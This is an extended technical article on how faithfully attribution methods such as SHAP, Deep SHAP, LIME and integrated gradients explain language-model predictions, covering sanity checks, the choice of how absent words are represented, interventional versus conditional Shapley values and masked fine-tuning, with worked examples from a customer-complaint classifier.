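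This is the only one of the four tests with a known right answer, but the answer covers only the planted rule. A method that finds an invented word may still miss the subtler patterns that a model learns from ordinary text. Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two possible labels, and they didn't include SHAP. Even a method with a perfect score can leave out part of the rule, because highlighting both words of an ordered pair doesn't show that their order matters.

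### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explained the original network should change.

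Maps made from plain gradients changed, while those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using any trained model. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. That network had learned no real connection between images and labels, so a map that looks the same for it as for a network trained on the true labels can't be explaining such a connection.

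The maps can also mislead anyone who judges them by eye. After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, because the method multiplies its result by the input image. But the ranking of positive and negative scores no longer correlated with the original ranking.

This test is easy to pass. Even a method that turned the parameters into meaningless numbers would pass, because its output would change with them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that Deep SHAP's maps change with the parameters, which rules out one serious failure but doesn't show that the scores are right.

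A method that fails a sanity check on one task may pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked different. The paper concludes that the outcome of the check depends on the images and the task.

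### Agreement and validity

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company Guide Labs draws on this work for a general definition. An attribution is faithful, for a chosen set of interventions and a chosen tolerance, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered interventions of that kind.

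Suppose an attribution assigns "refund" a contribution of 2.0 to the billing logit. Hiding the word should then lower the logit by 2.0. If the logit falls by 1.7, the error is 0.3, so the attribution passes a test with a tolerance of 0.5. The test is valid only if the model saw texts with hidden words during training. Otherwise, the unfamiliar input may cause part of the fall.

The linear model of the made-up score fails on agreement because it wrongly predicts what happens when someone's group changes, even though it matches every score in the data. According to Guide Labs, gradients usually fail on agreement too, because they measure the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word. Methods that delete or replace words in an ordinary model fail on validity.

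Whether an explanation is faithful depends heavily on the choice of interventions. If "charged" and "refund" are each enough for the model to predict billing, hiding either one changes nothing, so scores of zero for both words are faithful when words are hidden one at a time. Hiding both may lower the billing logit by 3, and the same scores are then unfaithful because they predict no change.

For attributions to named concepts, Guide Labs distinguishes causal from semantic faithfulness. Causal faithfulness requires agreement, validity, and that the model actually uses the scored variables to compute its output. Semantic faithfulness requires that each variable's human label accurately describes what it encodes, and that the labelled variables account for at least a set share of the prediction. The developer must report the residual. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry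 information about gender. Its score could correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but a reader would be wrong to think that only sports had affected the output.

Checking a label requires human judgement, but people can compare the label with the texts that activate the variable without guessing how the model works. This matters for models that developers describe as interpretable by design, such as Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs built to meet its own definition of the term. Jacovi and Goldberg would test such a claim in the same way as any post-hoc explanation. Their example is attention, which some researchers considered inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness.

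### A model's own written reasoning

Language models can also produce explanations in prose, either before an answer, as chain-of-thought reasoning, or after it. To be faithful, these should also give reasons that match whatever would change the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the causal effect of each concept in a question with how often the model's explanations cite it as a reason. If changing an applicant's gender often changes a model's answer but its explanations never mention gender, the explanations are unfaithful. Other tests alter the reasoning, for example by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with dots, and count it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked seven tests on cases where they knew the right result. In one example, two versions of a model both answer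 that Paris is not the capital of France, one because it was edited to make Berlin the capital and the other because it was edited to make London the capital. For the Berlin version, a good test should rate the explanation that mentions Berlin as more faithful. All seven tests often did no better than chance on such pairs. The experiments used fairly small models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, but they suggest that passing one of these tests is not enough to show that written reasoning is faithful.

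### When the tests disagree

These tests often disagree, which suggests that they don't all measure the same quality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues that popular tests correlate only weakly, and that the best explanation method on one test is often the worst on another. *DocXEval* (2026) compared tests on models that process documents as both text and images. One test had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with several others, but two had no correlation with the rest and couldn't reliably distinguish the explanation methods. For written explanations, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests to four language models' answers to a set of common-sense questions. The tests gave opposite verdicts in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

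Some of this is measurement error, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the tests also measure different things. They prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a customer writes, "The parcel is fine, but you charged me twice and I want a refund", and the network gives billing 0.90. One explanation names only "refund" and the other only "fine":

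| Explanation | Without the word | With only the word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "fine" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

"Refund" alone is enough for the network to classify the complaint as billing, but the network can do without it because "charged" remains. "Fine" alone is little evidence for billing, but removing it lets "parcel" shift the classification towards delivery. Sufficiency therefore favours "refund" and comprehensiveness favours "fine", and both results are correct. Shanklin and colleagues prove the same about a third measure, infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change, taken over many random changes to the input.

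Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately represents the model" leaves several choices open, including which changes to try, what counts as a good result and how to combine the results, and that the purpose of the explanation has to settle them. For example, US lenders must give the principal reasons when they refuse a loan, and one bank has proposed selecting those reasons by their average Shapley-based contribution. They find that the legal setting justifies some of the choices in the bank's procedure but not others.

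Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, instead of asking whether it is faithful in general, since a counterexample will nearly always turn up. For the retailer, this approach could mean reporting that the highlights are reliable for short billing complaints but not for long messages about several orders.

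## Shapley values and the problem of the absent word

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way for players to divide what they earn together. Each player's share is the average amount they add to the earnings when they join the group, taken over every order in which the players could join. To explain a language model this way, an analyst treats the words of a text as the players and the model's output as their earnings. The calculation needs an output for every possible group of words, but a language model takes whole texts as input. The analyst therefore has to decide what to put in place of an absent word, and the scores depend on that decision.

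### The average over every order

Take a model that rates film reviews, with positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for criticism. For the phrase "not bad", suppose it gives these outputs:

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "not" and "bad" | 2 |

The two words can join in two orders. If "not" comes first, it moves the output from 0 to −1, and "bad" then moves it to 2. If "bad" comes first, it moves the output to −3, and "not" then raises it by 5, to 2.

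| Order | "not" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 | 3 |
| "bad", then "not" | 5 | −3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 0 |

For a game with *n* players, the Shapley value of player *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include *i*. The payoff of the group is v(S), so the second bracket is what *i* adds to it. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. With three players, for example, one particular player comes before *i* and the other comes after in 1 order out of 6.

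Deleting "bad" lowers the output from 2 to −1, even though the word's score of 0 might suggest that the model ignored it. "Bad" adds 3 when "not" is present and subtracts 3 when it isn't, so the two effects cancel in the average. Deleting "not" lowers the output by 5, although its score is 2. Under the agreement condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, these scores are therefore unfaithful for single-word deletions, because they predict the wrong effect both times. They do correctly predict the effect of removing both words at once.

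The sign of a score can mislead too. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, gives the example of a sickness score that is 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes after cough, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. Cough has the same value. Yet curing this patient's fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this puzzle and in one about sharing a prize, the answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the scores of LIME or of DeepLIFT, an older method for neural networks. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this agreement is evidence that Shapley values are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

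### Why this average and not another

The main argument for Shapley values is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

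*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this by writing a game as a sum of simple parts, each of which is nonzero only when every member of a particular group is present. Within one part, the dummy property gives players outside the group zero, while symmetry and efficiency together give the members equal shares. By linearity, each player's share in the whole game is the sum of its shares in the parts. The "not bad" game has one part worth −1 when "not" is present, one worth −3 when "bad" is present, and one worth 6 when both are. Splitting the 6 equally gives −1 + 3 = 2 for "not" and −3 + 3 = 0 for "bad", the same values as before.

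The dummy property requires a score of zero for any word that never changes the output, but a word with a score of zero may still change the output a great deal.

Lundberg and Lee brought this result into machine learning in two steps. In 2016, Lundberg and Lee, in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, called the scores "expectation Shapley values" and justified them by efficiency, symmetry and a monotonicity condition that the economist Peyton Young had used in 1985. The 2017 paper renamed them SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. It considers every method whose explanation is a base value plus one number for each input that is present, a class that covers LIME, DeepLIFT and four other methods. Within this class, it asks for three properties:

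- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the scores add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is already absent from the case gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every context, the input's score must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values have these three properties and that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019). Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A method that always adds the inputs in the same order satisfies the three conditions but gives all the credit to the last input, whereas Shapley values give each input a third of the credit. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores a symmetry condition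 and proves that the values are then unique. SHAP's scores don't change, but the argument for them needs an explicit assumption of equal treatment.

Uniqueness also depends on treating each input as either present or absent. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when inputs can take any value in between, infinitely many methods have the four classic properties. Their example is a model that adds two numbers and cubes the result. For inputs of 5 and 1, with zero as the baseline, the output is 216. Shapley values split this into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients splits it into 180 and 36.

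### Sampling, Kernel SHAP and LIME

A text of 20 words has more than a million possible groups of words, so analysts estimate Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. The simplest way is to draw some orders at random, add the words in each order, and average what each word contributes. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy. It draws random groups of words, records the output for each, and fits a weighted sum with one coefficient per word. A group of *k* words out of *M* gets the weight

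(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ],

where C(M, k) is the number of groups of that size. In a four-word text, each single word and each group of three gets a weight of 0.25, and each pair gets 0.125. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full one, which forces the weighted sum to match the model exactly on both. With every group included, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

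LIME fits the same kind of weighted sum, but it gives the most weight to texts that resemble the original and may add a penalty for using many words. These settings are judgement calls and generally don't produce Shapley values. For "not bad", suppose the full phrase gets a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.25. The best fit then has a base value of −2.67 and scores of 3 for "not" and 1 for "bad", which add up to 1.33 instead of the model's output of 2. In a test by Lundberg and Lee on a decision tree with ten inputs, LIME's weights even reversed the direction of some estimated effects.

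The weighted sum may still fit badly. The Shapley values for "not bad" predict an output of 2 for "not" alone and 0 for "bad" alone, both 3 too high. Drawing more samples can't reduce this error, because no single score for "bad" can be right both with and without "not".

### What the model reads when a word is absent

In the "not bad" example, the payoff of "bad" alone was simply given as −3. To measure it on the sentence "The film was not bad", an analyst has to take out "not" and run the model on what remains. There are several ways to do this:

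| Rule for absence | What the model reads without "not" |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "The film was bad" |
| Mask token | "The film was ___ bad", with a special token in the gap |
| Fixed neutral word | "The film was so bad" |
| Resampling | "The film was plot bad", "The film was and bad" and so on, with the outputs averaged |

"So" makes the criticism stronger in this position. Suppose it lowers the output for "bad" alone from −3 to −5, and the other three payoffs stay the same. "Not" now adds −1 or 7, which averages 3, and "bad" adds −5 or 3, which averages −1. The score of "bad" has fallen from 0 to −1, although the model and the review haven't changed.

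Both sets of scores have all four properties, since the theorem applies only after someone has chosen the payoffs. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that because so many payoffs are possible, the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as a reason to trust any particular version. That is a little strong, because the theorem rules out other ways of dividing a given set of payoffs. But it doesn't determine which payoffs to use, and that choice turned a zero into −1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds the same choice throughout the field. It describes 26 explanation methods by how they remove inputs, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results.

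Deletion is simple, but it can change the meaning of the words that remain. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows written out as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Removing the "5" leaves "Age: 0", which describes a newborn instead of a person of unknown age. TabSHAP therefore treats each field as one player and removes its name and value together. This works because a table has clear units, whereas in ordinary prose the analyst has to decide whether to treat "not bad" as one player or two.

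Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the other words in place. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) prefers a mask token to an all-zero or average vector, which can give the model artificial information. Its example masks "green" in "He is a green hand". It claims that this removes the word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts", which are signs that the text is unlike the training data. The claim is plausible for a model that has learned to treat the mask as missing information, but a model that has never seen the token may react to it unpredictably.

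Analysts can also write a neutral version of the whole text and use its words to replace the absent ones. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) does this with FinBERT, a model that scores financial news from −1 to 1. FinBERT scored a sentence saying that a company reported strong earnings for this quarter at 0.94, and the neutral version, "The company reported financial statement for this year", at −0.04. Shapley values divide the 0.98 difference into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter".

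These scores explain the difference between two particular sentences, which is easier to interpret than a comparison with nothing. Chen and Guo also prove that if the model's output is at least as high with a word as with its replacement in every context, the word's Shapley value can't be negative. But this guarantee is relative to the replacement. If the neutral version had said "good" where the original said "strong", "strong" would probably have received much less credit.

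Sundararajan and Najmi consider this dependence useful. A lender can compare a rejected applicant with a baseline of the same age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what she can change. But the applicant then has to know which baseline the lender chose. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tests attribution methods on six language models, says that results depend on whether the test masks or replaces tokens, and that researchers should compare methods only under identical changes. For the same reason, a SHAP score is incomplete without the rule used to represent absent inputs.

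### Interventional and conditional values

Averaging over replacements from real data avoids relying on a single baseline, but it leaves open whether the replacements should fit the words that remain. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP's payoff as the model's average output given the known inputs, so by this definition they should fit. This average is hard to calculate, so in practice Lundberg and Lee often assume that the inputs are independent and draw replacements without regard to the known ones.

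Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. Their example has two inputs that always agree, and a model that uses only one of them. In the retailer's terms, suppose half of all complaints contain both "refund" and "charged" and half contain neither. The network outputs 1 if it finds "refund" and 0 otherwise, and never uses "charged". For a complaint with both words, the two methods give these results:

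| | Interventional (replacements ignore the visible words) | Conditional (replacements fit the visible words) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither word visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only "charged" visible | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with only "refund" visible | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of "charged" | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of "refund" | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Because "refund" is always present when "charged" is, the conditional method gives "charged" half the credit for "refund", the word that the network does use. A reader of these scores would wrongly conclude that the network relies on both words. This mistake can be serious with sensitive inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional scores can suggest that a model uses a feature it is required to ignore and does ignore. Rudin raised a similar objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS, in which a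 correlated input could also get credit that belonged to others.

Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding facts in the world are related. To learn what an input does, an analyst should therefore set it by hand and leave the others as they usually are, which is what the interventional average does. In their tests on linear models, interventional values came closer than conditional values to the true contributions. But they defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what interventional values measure in a linear model. The experiment therefore couldn't have favoured conditional values, though it does show how much the two methods can differ.

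Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. After a tiny amount of random noise made every measurement unique, all ten inputs got identical scores. A single exact measurement then identifies the patient, so whichever input comes first takes all the credit, and each input comes first equally often. Averaging over similar patients reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be. Text has the same difficulty. Few reviews share their exact wording, so an analyst needs a second model to propose words that fit.

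Researchers still use conditional values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls them standard and estimates them with large pretrained models of tabular data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland defend them for risk management because interventional values test the model on combinations that never occur and can give implausibly large scores to strongly correlated inputs. In the complaint example, the interventional method runs the network on messages that contain "charged" but not "refund", although the retailer has never received such a message.

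*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between the two kinds of value depends on whether people want to learn about the model or about patterns in the data. For faithfulness as defined earlier, the interventional version is the better starting point because it gives no credit to an input that the model never uses. Despite their name, interventional values don't describe interventions in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes values that do, using known causal relations between the inputs. If losing a job leads to debt, for example, these values can give the job loss credit even if it affects the lending model's output only through the debt.

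Replacements that fit the context can mislead in another way, because they have meanings of their own. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examined a BERT model that classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One set of fitting replacements gave "practice is fun but brief", which the model rated 51% likely to be negative. Changing "practice" back to "plot" lowered the probability to 3%, so "plot" seemed to count strongly against a negative rating, although in Lu's reference ranking it was the second-strongest reason for one. Random replacements also gave "plot" and "but" the wrong rank in most cases.

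Lu's reference ranking came from testing candidates that language researchers had suggested, so, unlike a planted shortcut, it isn't known to be correct. The example is also a single review. But the difference between 51% and 3% shows how much credit can depend on a replacement that nobody intended as evidence. Lu proposes favouring replacements that by themselves give the model no information about the label.

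### Broken sentences

Every way of representing a missing word, except a well-chosen replacement, tends to produce text that nobody would write. Deletion tests of faithfulness have the same problem, and Shapley values need many such texts because they average over groups of words of every size. For a 20-word review, random orders produce versions with 18 words missing as often as versions with two missing. Training on ordinary sentences doesn't determine what the model should output for "The was ___ ___ but". A model can behave differently on such inputs than on real ones, so scores calculated from them may not describe what it does in normal use.

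*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows the effect on a classifier of brain scans. The classifier correctly found a tumour in the full image, but predicted a healthy brain after the researchers blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. A Shapley calculation would credit those irrelevant areas with helping to detect the tumour. Researchers measure this bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with parts randomly removed. If the retailer's network sent 40% of intact complaints to billing but 80% of masked ones, the masking itself would be pushing complaints towards billing.

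Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's outputs without changing the network. They multiply its logits by a small matrix and add a constant to each result, choosing these numbers so that predictions on damaged inputs match the network's predictions on the intact ones. For the retailer's three desks, this takes 12 numbers. On medical data, including exam questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the method reduced the bias and was competitive with remedies that need much more computation. On brain scans, it also improved the sufficiency of SHAP and LIME explanations.

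The correction uses only the logits, not the text, so it can remove a general tendency towards billing but can't account for why a particular fragment disrupted the network's prediction. The scores also describe the network together with its correction, so an analyst who wants to explain the original network has to assume that the correction removed only the effect of the damage.

### Training on masked text

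A more thorough remedy is to make missing words a normal part of training. BERT and similar models already learn by filling in masked words, but usually with only about 12% to 15% of the tokens masked, and they may forget what the mask means when developers later train them for a specific task. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, changed this later training, known as fine-tuning, for a model called RoBERTa:

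1. Leave half the examples in each training batch intact, so that the model stays accurate on normal text.
2. For each of the other examples, draw a masking rate at random between 0% and 100%.
3. Mask that share of its tokens, chosen at random, and train the model to give the correct label anyway.
4. Use both intact and masked texts to decide when to stop training.

The wide range of masking rates is important for Shapley values because, for a model trained only on texts with 15% of the tokens missing, a text with 90% missing is still outside its training distribution.

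Madsen and colleagues tested the method on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on intact text. They then masked every token, leaving only the length of the text to predict from. The best strategy is then to predict the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, so the masks were misleading them, while models trained on masked text did about as well. The researchers also compared the networks' internal vectors for masked test texts with those for validation texts. The two consistently resembled each other only in models trained on masked text, though this kind of test can only detect differences and can't prove that there are none.

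Masking is a fairer test of an explanation with these models. Madsen and colleagues masked the highest-ranked words step by step, recalculated the ranking each time, and measured how much further accuracy fell than when they masked random words. On film reviews, the method of removing one word at a time and recording the change scored 52%, where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 32%, and gradient times input scored −4%, slightly worse than random. Methods that use masking did best across the datasets, as expected from the models' training. The study didn't include SHAP, and it didn't compare these models with ordinarily fine-tuned ones because the test isn't valid for models that can't handle masks.

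The remedy requires access to the model and about twice as many passes through the training data. On two artificial reasoning tasks, training the larger model sometimes failed. Like remove-and-retrain, the remedy produces a different model, but developers can deploy that model and so test explanations on the one their users get.

Masked training also changes what a network learns. A network that would otherwise rely only on "refund" learns to use "charged" when "refund" is hidden. A Shapley average includes such cases, so "charged" gets some credit even if masking it in a complete complaint doesn't change the network's output. This credit resembles a conditional value, but here the network does use the word in some of the texts included in the average. Whether the credit belongs in an explanation of the complete complaint still depends on what people want to know.

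Most models that generate text predict the next token and have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggested adding one by masking random input tokens during training, or telling the model in its prompt that some of the text has been redacted, but left both ideas for future work. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B mainly to restore masked tokens, so its mask already stands for missing information.

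## How Deep SHAP works and where it approximates

Deep SHAP estimates Shapley values by working backwards through a neural network, layer by layer, instead of running the network on many incomplete inputs. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017 as a modification of DeepLIFT. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje tested DeepLIFT on images of digits and on DNA sequences in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). Deep SHAP is fast because it treats each nonlinear operation in the network as linear, but this approximation can produce wrong scores even for a network with two inputs. The approximation is even harder to justify for transformers, which contain operations that the original rules don't cover.

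### The backward pass

DeepLIFT explains why a network's output on one input differs from its output on a reference, which is DeepLIFT's word for a baseline. Deep SHAP uses the same procedure:

1. Choose a reference. For a text, this could be a sequence of the same length in which mask tokens replace all the words.
2. Run the network on both and record how much each unit (each number the network computes along the way) differs between the two runs.
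3. For each simple component, such as a weighted sum, compute a multiplier for every input to that component. The multiplier is the input's contribution to the change in the component's output, divided by the change in the input itself.
4. Work backwards from the output. Multiply the multipliers along each path that leads from an input to the output, and add up the paths.
5. Multiply each input's total by its difference from the reference. For a token, add the results across all the numbers in its vector.
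6. Repeat with other references and average the scores.

In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. Many networks also use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For a one-input function like this, the multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule.

In the earlier case, either "charged" or "refund" is enough for the retailer's network to predict billing. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent, and let the network's output be 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*). If a complaint contains both words, deleting either one doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero. But relative to a reference with neither word, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is 1/2, so each word gets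 a score of 1/2, which is its exact Shapley value.

DeepLIFT's designers chose its rules by judgement. Lundberg and Lee called the rules "intuitive, but arbitrary" in 2016 and proposed deriving each component's multipliers from its exact Shapley values instead. The two approaches give different results for a function that returns the largest of its inputs. Suppose three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group wins $1 for each correct answer by its best member, for a total of $5. Under the gradient rule, which DeepLIFT used for this function, the first man gets the whole prize. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the second man would have won $4 without the first.

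Users also have to decide which output to explain. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the logit to the probability, because a probability can't rise above 1 however strong the evidence becomes. In their example, an input of 50 moves the probability from 0.5 to almost 1 and gets a score of 0.5. If that input doubles to 100 and a second input is also 100, the probability is still almost 1, so each input gets 0.25, half the first input's earlier score.

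### Why it is cheap

For one reference, Deep SHAP needs one forward run on the text, one on the reference and one backward pass, however many words the text has. With 100 references, it needs roughly 100 times as much work. Adding the words of a 500-word complaint one by one in a random order takes about 500 forward runs, and a stable estimate may need hundreds of random orders. The exact calculation would cover 2⁵⁰⁰ groups of words.

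The backward pass is also easy to program. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the Rescale rule amounts to ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, with a different slope at each nonlinear function. In a ReLU network with no constant terms and an all-zero reference, every multiplier equals the gradient, so the scores reduce to gradient times input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes a similar equivalence. Gradient times input found only about 30% of the planted words in BERT, but BERT doesn't meet these conditions, so Deep SHAP's scores for it would differ.

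### A two-word example that goes wrong

Suppose the retailer's network has a unit for complaints about double charges, and the unit computes

f = ReLU(2*a* + *b* − 2),

where *a* stands for "charged" and *b* for "twice". The output is 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever word joins second adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the exact Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2.

Deep SHAP starts from the reference with neither word, where the ReLU's input is −2 and its output is 0. With both words present, both are 1. The input has risen by 3 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. Multiplying each word's weight by 1/3 gives 2/3 for "charged", which has a weight of 2, and 1/3 for "twice", which has a weight of 1.

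Both sets of scores add up to 1, the full change in the output. DeepLIFT's rules guarantee this total for any network they cover, so a correct total isn't evidence that the individual scores are right. The error can also be much larger. All three networks below give the same output for every combination of the two words:

| Network | Exact Shapley values | Deep SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
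| ReLU(2*a* + *b* − 2) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| ReLU(9*a* + *b* − 9) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.10 |

Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, while Deep SHAP's attributions also depend on how the network computes those outputs. Two networks that produce the same output for every input can therefore get different explanations. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) lists this as an inherent limitation of the method.

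Shrikumar and colleagues also proposed a more careful rule, RevealCancel, for cases in which some inputs push a unit up and others push it down. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(*r* − 2*n*), where *r* stands for "refund" and *n* for "not", and a customer writes that she does not want a refund. The output is 0 with both words or with neither, so the Rescale rule gives each word a score of 0. RevealCancel puts the upward and downward pushes in separate groups and calculates exact Shapley values for the two groups. It correctly gives "refund" 0.5 and "not" −0.5. It doesn't help with "charged twice", because both words push upwards and are therefore in the same group.

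In the DNA experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise sequences that contained both of two patterns. The Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, near the output, corrected this, but using it in the earlier layers as well made the scores noisier. The researchers think this is because RevealCancel can give credit to the inputs of inactive units in those layers, and those inputs may be only noise. Chen and colleagues point out that splitting the inputs into more groups would give further versions of the rule, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

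### One average reference, or many references

In the 2017 paper, Deep SHAP uses a single reference, the average of the inputs in a dataset. Chen and colleagues, two of whom invented the method, say the original description was so brief and informal that it is hard to tell exactly how Deep SHAP differed from DeepLIFT. They also prove that using one average reference is correct only for linear models. Other models require computing scores separately for many references and then averaging them.

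The double-charge unit shows the difference. Suppose the dataset has one complaint with neither word and one with both, so the average output is 0.5. The scores for a complaint with both words should then add up to 0.5. Averaging the scores over the two references gives 0.33 and 0.17, which have the right total, but the exact values are 0.25 each. Averaging the two complaints into a single reference gives half of each word and an output of 0, so the scores are 0.67 and 0.33, which add up to 1 instead of 0.5. For a language model, the average of many word vectors generally doesn't correspond to any word. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) still follows the older practice, approximating Shapley values by running DeepLIFT with the average training input as its reference.

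A single reference also gives no credit to any input that matches it, because the final step multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference. Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier's decisions about photographs of black objects, such as a plane and a horse. The black pixels got almost no credit with an all-black reference, but a large share with 1,000 random training images as references. Likewise, a word in a text gets a score of zero if the reference has the same word at the same position.

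Choosing different references also changes the question being asked. Chen and colleagues explained a prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. With the general population as references, his age and sex were among the main reasons. With other older men as references, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. They recommend grouping people by characteristics they can't change and drawing references from the person's own group. In their tests, 1,000 references were enough for consistent scores.

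### The assumptions

Lundberg and Lee derive Deep SHAP from two assumptions:

- **Independent inputs:** the method fills in missing inputs without regard to the ones that remain.
- **Linearity:** the network behaves as if it were linear between the reference and the input, so the scores of its components can be multiplied together.

*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (2024) warns that assuming features are independent can lead to incorrect attributions when they aren't, though interventional Shapley values by definition fill in missing inputs as if they were independent of the known ones. In the double-charge example, the linearity assumption fails. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces that meet at bends, and Deep SHAP draws a straight line across any bend between the reference and the input.

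### Attention, softmax and layer normalization

Lundberg and Lee name three kinds of components whose exact Shapley values are quick to calculate: linear functions, functions that take a maximum, and activation functions with a single input. Of these, transformers routinely use only linear functions and single-input activation functions, and they also contain other kinds of operations.

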